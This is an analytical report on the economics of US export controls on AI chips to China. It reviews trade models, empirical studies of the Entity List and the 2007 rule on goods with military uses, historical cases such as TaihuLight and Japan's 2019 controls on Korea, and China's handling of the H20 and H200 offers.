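If the supplier's margin is 100 on the final product and 40 on the input, at least 60 percent of the imports must replace inputs that the competitor would have made itself for the supplier to break even. The sale is most attractive when it would greatly reduce the competitor's own production of the input, because the supplier then takes over that business without making the competitor much stronger.

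The table applies the model's equations to invented numbers. The price of the final product is 100 minus the total quantity sold, and each input costs the supplier 10 to make. The figures are the total profits that the supplier's country earns from inputs and final products. The last column assumes that a separate company sells the input and sets the price that maximizes its own profit.

| What the competitor can make itself | Refuse to sell | Sell at the country's best price | Sell at an independent seller's best price |
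|---|---|---|---|
| No inputs | 2,025 | No sale pays | 1,744 |
| Any number at 40 each | 1,600 | 1,900 | 1,744 |
| Five at 20 each, and no more | 1,806 | No sale pays | 1,548 |

If the competitor can't make the input itself, refusing to sell gives the supplier a monopoly. But if the competitor can make as many as it wants for 40 each, refusing accomplishes nothing. Selling at just under 40 instead earns the supplier an extra 300 and barely changes the competitor's costs.

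The last row is more surprising. Spencer and Jones find that if the competitor has a fixed supply of its own inputs, the case for refusing to sell is stronger, even though refusing no longer keeps the competitor out of the market. Having its own inputs makes the competitor willing to pay less for imports, and because it can't make more of them, the imports displace none of its production. A supply that responds readily to prices strengthens the case for selling.

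Opponents of H200 sales believe the last row roughly describes China, because shortages of memory and equipment limit Huawei's output. Supporters believe the row above is a better description, because Chinese chipmakers are ready to expand if Nvidia stays away. Both could be right at different times, because a factory that can't make another chip this year may double its output in five years if investors expect enough orders.

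A tariff on the final product also makes selling the input more attractive. It lowers the supplier's margin on the final product, so the supplier loses less to a stronger competitor. If American AI companies can't sell their services in China, they have little business there to lose, but they could still lose customers in other countries.

The model is hard to apply to AI mainly because it assumes that both sides want profit. If Washington cared only about its lead in AI and not about Nvidia's profits, $m_I$ would be zero, and a sale would make sense only if it reduced the competitor's output of the final product. A cheaper input can't do that in a model with a single round of production, but it could over several years if the competitor's own chip output fell by more than the imports added. A security argument for selling therefore depends on the slow crowding out in the earlier illustration,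 which this model leaves out.

### Why Nvidia would sell more than its country wants

Spencer and Jones (1992), in *Trade and protection in vertically related markets*, prove that a company selling only an input charges less for it than a company that also competes in the final product. Toshiba was the second kind of company. It made both memory chips and computers, so it took into account the harm to its computer business when a competitor got cheap memory. Nvidia is closer to the first kind, because it earns most of its money from chips, and stronger Chinese AI developers mainly hurt OpenAI, Anthropic and other American developers.

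In the first row of the table, an independent seller would earn about 338 from the competitor, but its country would lose about 619 in profits on the final product, leaving the country 281 worse off overall. Spencer and Jones treat the exports of a company that sells both the input and the final product as an approximation of the export restriction its government would want.

The two kinds of supplier set different prices even when selling is the right policy. In the second row, the independent seller charges 32.5 instead of just under 40. It sells more inputs than its country would like, and the country gives up 156 of the possible profit. This supports allowing limited sales with a fee or a cap, but it doesn't show what the cap should be.

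Spencer and Jones found that the conditions favoring a sale stay much the same if firms compete by setting prices instead of quantities. But the best choice between taxing and subsidizing exports can reverse, and they say their analysis is not meant for practical policy. Their model is therefore weak support for setting the fee on H200s at 25 percent, though the fee may still be a good idea.

### Lowering a rival's productivity

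Unlike limits on chip sales, US controls on chipmaking equipment are meant to make Chinese chip factories less productive. Liu, Rotemberg and Traiberman (2024) call this sabotage. In *Sabotage as Industrial Policy*, they ask whether a country can become richer by sabotaging another, and their main finding is that a little sabotage can be worse for the country doing it than a lot or none.

Their basic model has two countries, Home and Foreign, and many goods. Whichever country can make a good more cheaply supplies both. Home can change Foreign's productivity in a few of the goods that Foreign exports. If it makes Foreign more productive, those goods become cheaper and Home gains. If it makes Foreign slightly less productive, Foreign still makes the goods but charges more, so Home loses.

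If Foreign can no longer compete at all, production moves to Home. Demand for Home's workers raises their wages relative to Foreign's, and Home can then afford more imports. Against this, Home pays more for the goods it has taken over. The change in its real income is approximately

$$\epsilon\left[\frac{1}{(1+\theta)(1-\Phi)} - \ln c\right]$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the share of goods affected, $\Phi$ is the share of Home's spending that goes to imports, $\theta$ measures how strongly trade responds to costs, and $c$ is Home's cost of making the goods divided by Foreign's. For two equal countries with $\theta$ at 4, the first term in the brackets is 0.4, and Home gains as long as it can make the goods for less than about 1.5 times Foreign's cost. Above that ratio, Home is worse off than if it had not interfered with Foreign.

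Liu and colleagues extend the model and apply it to trade data. In semiconductors, they find that a partial cut in foreign productivity would lower American real income, while a complete cut would raise it. Weak equipment controls could therefore hurt the United States by raising prices without moving any production.

The model is much weaker evidence about the H200. It deals with goods that the other country already exports, and China exports plenty of ordinary chips but few advanced accelerators. In the model, the other country also never responds, for example by subsidizing its factories. The analysis leaves out learning, although Liu and colleagues note that learning matters in semiconductors and would give a country another reason to hold a rival's industry back. Real income is also a poor measure of success for a policy meant to keep an advantage in AI, because a country might accept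 a small loss of income for a larger lead, or gain income while its rival catches up.

### Building a substitute to get a better offer

Arms sales are a closer comparison in one respect, because governments care how the buyer will use the goods. Levine, Mouzakis and Smith (2000), in *Arms export controls and emerging domestic producers*, start from the problem that an embargo raises the effective price of imported weapons and so makes home production more attractive. They compare free trade, controls that exporting countries set separately, and controls that those countries coordinate like a cartel. They conclude that the possibility of domestic production significantly changes all three.

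The effect on price applies only partly to AI chips. As long as chipmaking equipment and memory limit Huawei's output, an embargo raises the reward for domestic production faster than it raises production. Coordination among exporters therefore matters more for equipment than for accelerators, because the equipment comes from several countries, while American companies design the best accelerators.

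A country that buys an input can bargain by threatening to develop its own. *Strategic Trade Policy When Domestic Firms Compete Against Vertically Integrated Rivals* (Rodrik and Yoon, 1989) models a company that can either develop an input or buy it from a foreign competitor. Under reasonable assumptions about costs, the foreign company always sells unless refusing would give it a monopoly. The buyer's government does best by offering a subsidy larger than the full cost of developing the input. It never has to pay, because the offer alone makes the foreign company supply the input on better terms.

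Australia had an experience a little like this, except that it did pay to develop a substitute. *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology* (Hall and Wylie, 2010) describes how the United States refused to give Australia electronic warfare systems that protect fighter aircraft. Australia spent many years developing its own, with some success. The United States eventually granted access, and in 2009 Australia stopped its own work on such systems for fast jets.

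People who favor selling to China could cite this as evidence that access can end a substitute programme. But Hall and Wylie say that cause and effect are still debated, and they have only one case. Australia was also a close ally with good reason to expect continued supply. China doesn't have that assurance, so it might buy the chips and keep its own programme.

### Software that gains value as more people use it

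CUDA has what economists call a network externality, because it is worth more to each programmer when others use it too. *Revisiting Strategic Protectionism in Network Markets* (Hashimzade and Sun, 2026) studies trade in goods with this property. In its model, two firms from different countries sell to customers in one of those countries. Each government can subsidize its own firm's research, and the importing country can also tax the foreign firm's sales.

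The customers can be an industry that uses the two products as inputs. The model could then represent Chinese AI developers choosing between Huawei's chips and Nvidia's, with China as the importing country. The price that customers will pay for product $i$ is

$$p_i = a + r_i - (1 - b_i)\,q_i - m\,q_j$$

Here $a$ is basic demand, $r_i$ is the quality added by research, and $q_i$ and $q_j$ are the quantities of the two products. The parameter $b_i$ is the strength of the network effect, and $m$ measures how easily one product replaces the other.

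Without a network effect, each extra unit a firm sells lowers its price by one. With $b_i$ at 0.4, each extra unit lowers the price by only 0.6, because a larger group of users makes the product more valuable. The network effect therefore enlarges both gains and losses in sales. A change that would reduce Nvidia's sales by 100 without the network effect reduces them by about 167 with it, before counting any change in Huawei's sales or in either firm's research.

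When the two products are substitutes, a tax on the foreign firm reduces its output and research and increases the home firm's. An American export ban would affect the American and Chinese chipmakers in much the same way as a Chinese import tax, except that Beijing would collect no revenue. This supports ITIF's complaint that the ban was protecting China's chipmakers on Beijing's behalf.

In the model, a subsidy in one country also raises the other country's best subsidy. With the paper's cost figures for research that lowers production costs ($m = 0.25$ and $b = 0.3$), the exporting country's best subsidy covers about 4.5 percent of its firm's research costs if the importing country offers no subsidy, and about 7.4 percent if the importing country covers half of its own firm's costs. Subsidies for Huawei could therefore lead to larger subsidies for its American competitors, and vice versa.

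Hashimzade and Sun compare this policy contest with a world in which neither government intervenes. When the products are moderately close substitutes, the importing country gains and the exporting country loses in all their examples. Both countries can gain if the network effect is strong and the products are very different or complement each other. Nvidia and Huawei chips do mostly the same work, so a gain for China and a loss for the United States seem more likely than a gain for both. That outcome would be less likely if Chinese companies used Nvidia chips for training and Huawei chips for inference.

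Even an outcome in which both countries gain could worry Washington, because part of the gain is more productive Chinese AI developers. The model leaves out this concern. It measures the exporting country's gain only by its firm's profits, net of subsidies, regardless of what customers do with the product. The model also doesn't include time, so it can't show how many years developers would keep using CUDA after a ban, or how soon Huawei's software could replace it.

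### A buyer that expects to be cut off

Selling chips to create dependence works only if the buyer is willing to depend on them. Another simple illustration shows why it might refuse. Suppose that relying on imports, instead of building an industry, benefits a rival by $B$ a year. Each year there is a chance $q$ that the seller will cut it off, which would then cost the rival $C$. Ignoring any difference in value between years, the rival accepts dependence if

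$$B > qC \quad\text{or}\quad C < \frac{B}{q}$$

If the yearly chance of a cut-off is 10 percent, the rival will accept a possible loss worth up to ten years of benefits, but at 50 percent it will accept only two years' worth. The seller's leverage is this possible loss, $C$, which it could inflict by stopping supply. The rival will therefore allow the seller less leverage when a cut-off seems more likely.

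A rival that judges the risk correctly won't buy if its expected loss from cut-offs, $qC$, exceeds its benefit from the trade. A plan to get China "addicted" and then cut it off would therefore work best as a surprise. But American officials have discussed the idea in public, and after the 2025 halt in H20 sales, Beijing probably doesn't think the chance of a cut-off, $q$, is small.

Individual companies may still take the risk. Alibaba gets the full benefit of a better chip but would bear only part of the national loss if a cut-off stalled Chinese AI. In *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) use this kind of gap between private and national interests to explain when a state should step in. One of their cases is an essential good with few substitutes, from suppliers that an adversary could block. Their examples include integrated circuits since 1980 and Chilean nitrates,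 which Germany used to make explosives but could not import during the First World War because of a British blockade.

A government that sees chips this way can let companies buy imports while still paying domestic chipmakers to keep expanding. This is close to the worst result for the seller because the imports immediately add to the rival's compute and domestic output hardly falls, so $\kappa$ stays near zero. Fear of a cut-off can even increase purchases temporarily, as companies stockpile chips before the next policy change.

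Distrust also undoes the bargain that Rodrik and Yoon describe, because a buyer that expects the seller to withdraw later has to build the factories anyway. Similarly, Spencer and Jones argue that the mere possibility of export restrictions on any input greatly increases the incentive to secure supplies. They suggest long-term contracts as one answer, but an export licence that Washington can revoke at any time is a poor basis for such a contract.

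Washington could make dependence more attractive by promising never to cut China off. If China believed the promise, its chipmakers might lose more business, and $\kappa$ would rise. But Washington would have given up its leverage and would have to keep supplying the chips. In the earlier illustration, steady sales set the rival back only if they eventually displace more compute than they provide. China would have to accept that net loss year after year, even though it would remain free to reinvest in its own factories.

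## What studies of export controls have found

Studies of past export controls follow Chinese firms that lost access to American goods and record what happened to their research, patents and sales. They don't measure the crowd-out ratio, which is how much domestic output imports displace. They also study the effects of blocking sales, whereas selling H200s would reverse an earlier block. A firm that has already hired engineers and designed a substitute may keep both after imports return.

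### The 2007 rule on goods with military uses

In June 2007 the US Commerce Department began to require a licence for certain civilian goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put them to military use. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the effects of this rule from the way officials wrote it. A 2006 draft covered 77 categories of goods. After public comments, officials reviewed how militarily useful each item was, how much of it the United States exported and whether other countries sold it. They dropped 18 categories and controlled the other 59.

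The dropped categories supply a comparison group. Some Chinese firms had imported controlled goods before 2007, and others had imported goods from the dropped categories but none from the controlled ones. If $T$ is the average outcome for the first group, such as its spending on research and development (R&D), and $C$ is the average for the second, the estimated effect of the rule is

$$(T_{\text{after}} - T_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

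Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Subtracting the second bracket removes changes that affected both groups, such as the general growth in Chinese patenting. The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

The affected firms' imports of controlled goods fell by 89.5 percent from the United States and by 55.4 percent from the world as a whole, so other foreign suppliers did not make up for the lost American supply. The firms' R&D spending rose by 49.1 percent, their patent applications by 41.3 percent and their number of active inventors by 30.4 percent. Patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 percent and other applications by 41.6 percent, which suggests that firms did more than try to copy what they could no longer buy. The increase came mostly from private firms, began soon after 2007 and lasted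 until the data ended in 2013.

These results support the argument that refusing to sell encourages the buyer to innovate, but the evidence for R&D is weaker than the evidence for patents. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a very similar one, the increases in patents and inventors remained statistically significant, but the increase in R&D spending did not. Officials also did not choose the dropped categories at random. They cared most about military value, and Beijing may have been pushing firms to do more research in militarily valuable fields anyway.

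The affected firms did more research, but their sales fell by 3.4 percent and their capital by 5.7 percent relative to the comparison firms. Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra innovation eventually made the firms much more productive.

### What happens to firms on the Entity List

The Entity List names organisations instead of goods. The US government added at most 25 Chinese firms a year to it before 2018 and has added about 140 a year since, according to *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026). Studies of these firms reach conflicting conclusions.

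Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, compared manufacturers on China's stock exchanges before and after Washington listed some of them. Firms' R&D intensity, which is R&D spending relative to firm size, rose by 16.58 percent in the year after Washington listed them, partly because of government subsidies. But the extra spending had little effect on the firms' innovation output, or even reduced it. The main weakness is that Washington doesn't choose firms at random, and the study does not correct for this.

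World Bank economists Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found in *Technological Decoupling?* that listing firms under export controls reduced their innovation. They identified 182 listed firms in a global patent database and compared those listed from 2013 onwards with firms in the same sectors that had similar patent histories. Listed firms' patent applications fell by 9.9 percent. The fall was 14 percent when the economists weighted patents by how often later patents cited them, so the firms were producing fewer and weaker patents.

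The fall in patents came entirely from firms that had worked with American inventors before the listing, though Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2025) say "primarily" in a January 2025 revision. Firms without such partners filed at least as many patents as before. Listing also made firms less likely to work with Americans, which suggests that they lost ideas and expertise as well as equipment. Selling H200s would do little to restore that kind of contact, so this result is weak evidence on whether chip sales speed up or slow down the race.

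A listed firm may apply for fewer foreign patents because it expects to sell less abroad, so part of the fall in its foreign applications could reflect lost markets rather than fewer inventions.

In *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (2025), Hayakawa and Yang found no significant change in Chinese companies' R&D spending after listing. They used data on manufacturing and information technology companies from 2015 to 2022, and matched listed companies with others that had similar productivity, capital, state ownership and subsidies. After listing, total assets fell by about 6 percent and government subsidies rose by about 23 percent. Companies that could still get some licences built up inventories, while those that faced a presumption of denial got more subsidies.

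The study covers few listed companies and follows them for only about a year after listing, which is too short for most chip projects. The fall in assets also disappeared when Hayakawa and Yang used a different statistical method.

Albertson and colleagues studied firms' financial health over a longer period, from 2012 to 2024, and included private companies. Listed firms' revenue was 58 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, employment 33 percent lower and total assets 36 percent lower. The revenue shortfall grew from 35 percent in the first year to 82 percent in the fifth, although only firms listed before 2020 have five years of data. Listing had no significant effect on solvency, so firms did not appear to come closer to bankruptcy.

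These estimates cover only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list, because the others lacked enough financial data, including at least three years of it after listing. Firms that collapsed quickly are therefore missing, so the solvency result is less reassuring for Beijing than it sounds. A listed firm could also have moved business to a new company with a different name, which the data would record as lost business.

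### Why the studies disagree

The period a study covers matters because early Entity List listings mostly concerned weapons proliferation, while those since 2018 have also aimed to hold back Chinese technology companies. Yu, Wang and Zhang's *Research on the Influence of Export Control on Chinese Enterprise Innovation* used data from 2010 to 2017 and found that controls reduced innovation at first but forced firms to spend more on R&D in the long run. A study that ends a year after listing could therefore miss a later recovery.

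But the period studied can't explain all the differences in findings. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* covers listed companies from 2017 to 2022, almost the same years as Hayakawa and Yang, and finds that R&D and patent applications rose. *Export controls and innovation performance* (2024) also finds more innovation, in the firms on the list and across their industries.

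| Study | Years of data | Comparison firms | R&D | Patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | 2013–2022 | Other companies on the stock market | Up relative to firm size | Little change or down |
| Cao and colleagues | 2006–2021 | Same sector, similar patent history | Not studied | Down |
| Hayakawa and Yang | 2015–2022 | Similar productivity, capital, ownership and subsidies | No clear change | Not studied |
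| *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* | 2017–2022 | Other companies on the stock market | Up | Up |

The choice of comparison firms matters because the US government tends to list productive companies that already receive large subsidies and might have increased their R&D anyway. Huawei's R&D spending, for example, was already growing by about 19 percent a year from 2015 to 2018, the year before its listing. From 2018 to 2022 it grew more slowly, by about 12 percent a year, from 101.5 billion yuan to 161.5 billion. Still, Hayakawa and Yang found no significant effect even before they matched the companies, so matching does not fully explain why their result differs.

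Some of the disagreement comes from what each study measures. Hayakawa and Yang point out that R&D intensity rises when a company shrinks and its R&D stays the same. If R&D is constant and assets fall by 6 percent, the ratio of R&D to assets rises by

$$\frac{1}{0.94} - 1 \approx 6.4\%$$

This could account for part, but not most, of the 16.58 percent increase that Hu and colleagues found. The problem is much worse if a study divides R&D by revenue. A company whose revenue fell by 58 percent, the average in Albertson and colleagues, would have 2.4 times its previous R&D intensity even if its R&D spending stayed the same.

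All of these studies could also miss a response shared by firms across China. If Huawei's listing frightened every Chinese technology company into doing more research, the comparison firms would do more too, and subtracting their increase would hide the effect. Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge this possibility. For the race in AI, the national response matters more than the difference between two groups of Chinese firms.

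### The firms most like a Chinese chipmaker

When Washington blocks sales of the H200 to China, Alibaba loses an input and Huawei gains a possible customer. Most Entity List studies follow firms that have lost inputs, so their results apply more to Alibaba than to Huawei as a chip supplier. (Huawei is itself on the list, so it has lost inputs too.) A few studies examine domestic suppliers of the restricted goods, whose position is closer to Huawei's.

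Liu and colleagues studied the 2007 rule and identified 1,321 Chinese suppliers that made controlled goods and sold to affected importers. These suppliers' patent applications related to those goods rose by 361 percent, but from a low base of about 0.02 applications per supplier a year. The average increase was about 0.07 applications per supplier a year, or roughly 90 a year across the group.

The tax records that link suppliers to customers begin only in 2014, after the period of the study, so some suppliers may have won their customers because of the rule, by developing a replacement for an American product. Firms that tried and failed would then be missing, and the estimate would be too high.

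The World Bank study reached a similar but more cautious conclusion. Chinese firms in fields that supply technology to sanctioned fields filed slightly more patents, while those in fields that use technology from sanctioned fields filed fewer. Investors seem to expect a similar pattern. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* found that shares in the Chinese suppliers of newly listed firms rose 3.48 percent after adjusting for wider market movements, while shares in their American suppliers fell 2.93 percent. State-owned companies led the increase in innovation among the Chinese suppliers.

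Together these results make it likely that refusing to sell chips encourages research at Chinese chipmakers, even if it hurts the companies that wanted the chips. They don't show how much that research adds to the supply of chips.

### From patents to working chips

An inventor can get a patent without being able to manufacture the invention at scale. Making advanced chips also depends on know-how that companies often keep secret, such as the exact settings that raise a factory's yield. Chinese officials have often rewarded patents with subsidies, which gives firms another reason to file. Patent counts can therefore rise faster than technical ability. They can also fall when a company under sanctions makes real progress but files fewer patents to keep it secret.

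A memory shortage limits Huawei's output, and even good inventions may not relieve it. A better processor design could make each chip more powerful, while an invention in memory manufacturing could let the company finish more chips, but a total patent count doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of invention.

The substitutes that firms developed after 2007 were also probably easier to make than a replacement for Nvidia's chips. The rule covered many kinds of machinery and electronics, and a firm that lost one American component could often design or buy another that did the same job. A Chinese company trying to replace Nvidia needs a processor, memory, software and a factory.

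Export controls may also reduce the flow of foreign technology into China. *Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) compares technical fields affected by US restrictions with unaffected fields. American applications to China's patent office fell by 12 to 40 percent in the affected fields relative to the others. But patents are public, so Chinese engineers can still read the American versions. The fall may reflect changes in American companies' plans to sell in China more than changes in what Chinese engineers can learn.

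### What the controls cost American companies

Supporters of chip sales also argue that lost revenue in China means less money for American research. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, measured how investors reacted when Washington restricted sales to particular Chinese customers. It examined 250 such events between 2010 and 2022, which affected 156 American suppliers. The suppliers' share prices fell 2.5 percent relative to what wider market movements predicted. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together they lost $130 billion.

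American suppliers also stopped selling to Chinese customers that the rules did not restrict, perhaps because they feared these customers would pass goods on. Over the next three years, the suppliers did not find enough new customers elsewhere to make up for the loss. Their revenue, profits and employment fell relative to those of similar companies, but their investment in equipment and buildings did not fall significantly.

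The $130 billion figure measures what investors expected around the time of each announcement, and it covers every industry. Lost market value is also different from lost research spending. The finding about new customers applies poorly to AI chips in 2026, when American companies wanted more chips than Nvidia could deliver.

*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, by Andreas Schumacher for the think tank CSIS, covered only chip companies and found no harm to innovation. Schumacher examined 30 leading companies from the United States and allied countries and used what their managers told investors to decide which ones the controls had affected. After the United States added Huawei to the Entity List in 2019, affected and unaffected companies both increased R&D by about 30 percent from one two-year period to the next. After the October 2022 controls, affected companies increased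 it by 68 percent and unaffected ones by 27 percent.

The controls almost certainly did not cause that difference. They applied to advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and sales of those products boomed after 2022, so the affected companies had more money to spend. Those companies might have spent even more without the controls. The study also had no patent data for the period after October 2022, because patent offices publish applications about 18 months after companies file them. The study does show that companies could lose some Chinese sales and still expand their research very quickly.

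CSIS's *Collateral Damage* is more worried, and warns that the controls may undercut American innovation just as Washington spends billions to strengthen its chip industry. The size of the danger depends on how many sales the companies lose. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* estimates the effect of an extreme case, in which American companies lose the entire Chinese market for every kind of chip. Based on 2024 sales, they would lose about $77 billion in the first year. ITIF assumes that they would keep spending 17.7 percent of revenue on R&D, so research would fall by

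$$0.177 \times \$77 \text{ billion} \approx \$14 \text{ billion}$$

That is about a quarter of the $56 billion the industry spent in 2024.

Existing controls are much narrower than this. Bloomberg Intelligence estimates H200 sales in China at $10 billion a year. Under ITIF's formula, losing those sales would cut R&D by about $1.8 billion, or 3 percent of the industry's total. That figure is too high when Nvidia can use the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for American customers instead. It could be too low in a slump, because ITIF notes that companies usually cut R&D by more than their revenue falls.

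ITIF estimates that Chinese companies would gain only about $9 billion of the $77 billion in lost sales. South Korean companies would gain about $21 billion, and European, Taiwanese and Japanese companies would also gain more than Chinese ones. This is because ITIF makes the simplifying assumption that countries other than the United States would divide the lost sales in each product category according to their existing shares of the world market. That is plausible for ordinary memory chips, which Samsung and SK Hynix already sell in large numbers, but less so for AI accelerators. No South Korean or European company sells a close rival to Nvidia's accelerators, so Chinese chipmakers would probably take a larger share of those sales than ITIF assumes.

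### Suppliers in other countries

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a European Commission working paper, compares products and destinations affected by US controls with unaffected ones, using monthly exports of 32 categories of chips, equipment and materials from January 2017 to August 2024. It found that American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent, while other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66.2 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year. Equipment exports rose by 139 percent from the European Union and 65 percent from Japan, but Taiwan's exports of both chips and equipment to China fell.

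American exports of equipment did not fall significantly, so Chinese factories were probably not just replacing American machines with Dutch and Japanese ones. They may have bought extra machines because they expected the Netherlands and Japan to introduce their own controls, which both did in 2023. China was also subsidizing new chip factories throughout the period, and trade records can't show which of these led to the purchases. The records also can't show how many of the machines were suitable for making AI chips, because customs categories combine advanced equipment with the kind that makes chips for cars and appliances.

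Exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose about eight months after new controls. Other countries' exports of chips to China also rose at first, but by about the same point the increase had become a decrease. Washington had restricted chips before its allies agreed to restrict equipment. Because the machines can keep producing for many years, the American controls on chips might have helped increase China's later manufacturing capacity.

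This pattern fits the argument that equipment controls need cooperation between countries more than chip controls do. It also weakens the claim that refusing to sell China chips is enough to hold it back. Crosignani and colleagues found that companies on US control lists responded similarly, by taking on new Chinese suppliers and buying more from their existing suppliers outside the United States.

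### Intel's chips and the Sunway TaihuLight

A well-known case of substitution began in early 2015, when the US government refused to let Intel supply processors for an upgrade of Tianhe-2, a Chinese supercomputer that was then the fastest in the world. The government suspected that China was using such machines in nuclear weapons research. In June 2016 China unveiled Sunway TaihuLight, which took first place in the Top500 ranking of supercomputers. It had about 41,000 Chinese-designed processors and performed 93 quadrillion operations per second on the ranking's standard test, nearly three times as many as Tianhe-2.

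The American refusal did not start the TaihuLight project, though it may have brought it more money or attention. China had already been developing the Sunway line of processors for about a decade, and an earlier Sunway supercomputer had used them in 2011. Engineers could not have designed TaihuLight's processor and built the whole machine in the 14 months or so after the refusal. TaihuLight therefore does not prove, as people often claim, that a refusal can backfire within little more than a year.

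The Tianhe-2 upgrade that Washington had blocked is a better measure of how quickly China replaced Intel's chips. The refusal led Chinese engineers to design a different accelerator. The upgraded machine appeared in the Top500 ranking in 2018, about three years later than planned, so by this measure the refusal delayed China.

TaihuLight was also a narrower success than its ranking suggests. The standard test mainly measures arithmetic speed, and the machine's memory was slow relative to its processors. On another benchmark, which requires moving much more data, TaihuLight scored lower in 2016 than the older Tianhe-2. State laboratories could rewrite important scientific programs for the new processor, but ordinary companies could still buy Intel's chips, and the processor did not become a popular alternative among them.

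For AI, the TaihuLight case suggests that China can quickly produce an impressive machine if the state has already paid for years of development. It is much weaker evidence that China can supply a whole industry. TaihuLight needed about 41,000 processors that used ordinary memory, while Chinese AI companies want millions of accelerators with high-bandwidth memory. Cao and colleagues note that by 2021 the Wuxi supercomputing centre that houses TaihuLight was also on the Entity List.

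### Japan's controls on materials for Korean chipmakers

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labour, Japan tightened controls on exports to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which cleans and etches chips; photoresist, a light-sensitive coating used to print circuits; and fluorinated polyimide, which is used in displays. Japan still allowed the exports but replaced general permission with a licence for each shipment, so Korean companies had to worry that the next shipment might not arrive.

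Hydrogen fluoride was the easiest to replace. The chemical was already common, but making it pure enough for chip factories was difficult. By early 2020 the Korean company Soulbrain was producing a high-purity liquid version in large quantities. Korea's imports of hydrogen fluoride from Japan fell by almost 90 percent between 2018 and 2022, according to Korean trade figures.

Advanced photoresist was much harder to replace. Its suppliers develop it with chipmakers over many years, and a small change can ruin a chip. Korea looked for other sources, including a partly Japanese-owned joint venture in Belgium, and attracted investment from the American company DuPont. Japan still supplied about three-quarters of Korea's photoresist imports in 2022, down from more than 90 percent in 2018. Japan lifted the controls in March 2023.

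Korea had advantages that China lacks. It could buy materials and equipment from almost any other country, and Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the world's best chipmakers, could test new materials in their own factories. Even so, although Korea replaced one material quickly, it remained dependent on Japan for another. Making an AI accelerator requires many inputs as specialised as photoresist, and the scarcest of them limits how fast China's output can grow.

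The Korean case also suggests that selling chips under licence may not keep China dependent on them. Japan kept approving shipments, and Korean production never stopped for lack of materials, but the possibility of a refusal led Korean companies and their government to pay for alternatives. American licences for H200s can be revoked, which gives Chinese buyers a similar reason to keep buying Huawei's chips.

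## What China did when the chips were offered

In 2025 and 2026 the United States offered China two older chips, first the H20 and then the H200. American supporters of the sales expected Chinese companies to buy the chips and Huawei to lose business. The companies wanted the H200, but the Chinese government let in very few.

### The H20, from halt to refusal

Chinese companies had bought the H20 in large numbers before April 2025, when the Trump administration halted exports without warning. According to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, the administration lifted the halt about three months later. But in July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, and state media warned that foreign chips might allow surveillance, tracking or remote shutdown. Nvidia denied any wrongdoing. The Emerging Technology Observatory reports that in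 August *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, asked in a commentary how China could trust Nvidia without convincing proof of security. By September the government had forbidden companies to buy the chip.

China gave up fairly little by refusing the H20. The chip does 8-bit arithmetic at about 15 percent of the H200's speed, so Chinese chips could replace it more easily than they could replace a better chip.

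The refusal may have helped China get a better offer. In 2025, Chinese companies also showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, another Nvidia card cut down to meet the rules, because they hoped Washington would allow something more powerful, according to Stan (2026) in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s*. That December, Washington allowed the H200. This resembles Rodrik and Yoon's model, in which a buyer gets better terms by threatening to make the input itself. But Huang had lobbied for the H200 for months, so China's refusal was at most one of the reasons.

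### The argument inside China

Chinese commentators who wanted to buy the H200 pointed to a shortage of computing power. A *People's Daily* interview in July 2025 acknowledged that the Nvidia chips China could legally buy were too weak to train models with trillions of parameters. The financial newspaper *Securities Times* reported that the H100 and H200 were still preferred for heavy training.

The Emerging Technology Observatory finds four arguments against importing the chips. Washington could cut off supply again, and the chips might not be secure. Imports would also take customers from Chinese chipmakers just when they needed large orders, practical experience and feedback from users. Finally, developers who built everything on CUDA would find it more expensive to switch to Huawei's software later.

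The last two objections are almost the same as David Sacks's reasons for selling. He and the Chinese sceptics expected the chips to have the same effect on Huawei, but disagreed about whether that was desirable.

Beijing's decisions are better evidence of what officials believe than articles in state newspapers, which show what the leadership wants people to hear. Those decisions mostly matched the sceptics' view. The Observatory says the government has been cautious about H200 imports while giving domestic chipmakers as much as $70 billion in subsidies.

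### From approval to delivery

In early 2026 the Chinese government authorized Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance to buy 400,000 H200s, but the companies had not yet placed the orders, according to the Observatory. Beijing was also considering requiring companies to buy some domestic chips with every H200 order. On July 14 Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that there had been "minimal exports" so far, as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports.

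Beijing loosened its position that month. The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could get permission to buy a limited number of the chips for training. The officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips.

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the following weeks, according to a *Financial Times* report cited in Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had to approve each purchase. It wanted most of the chips Washington had licensed for each company to stay off the mainland, and regulators directed buyers towards Hong Kong. Tom's Hardware points out that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them. At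 the server power IFP lists, 100,000 H200s would need about 130 megawatts.

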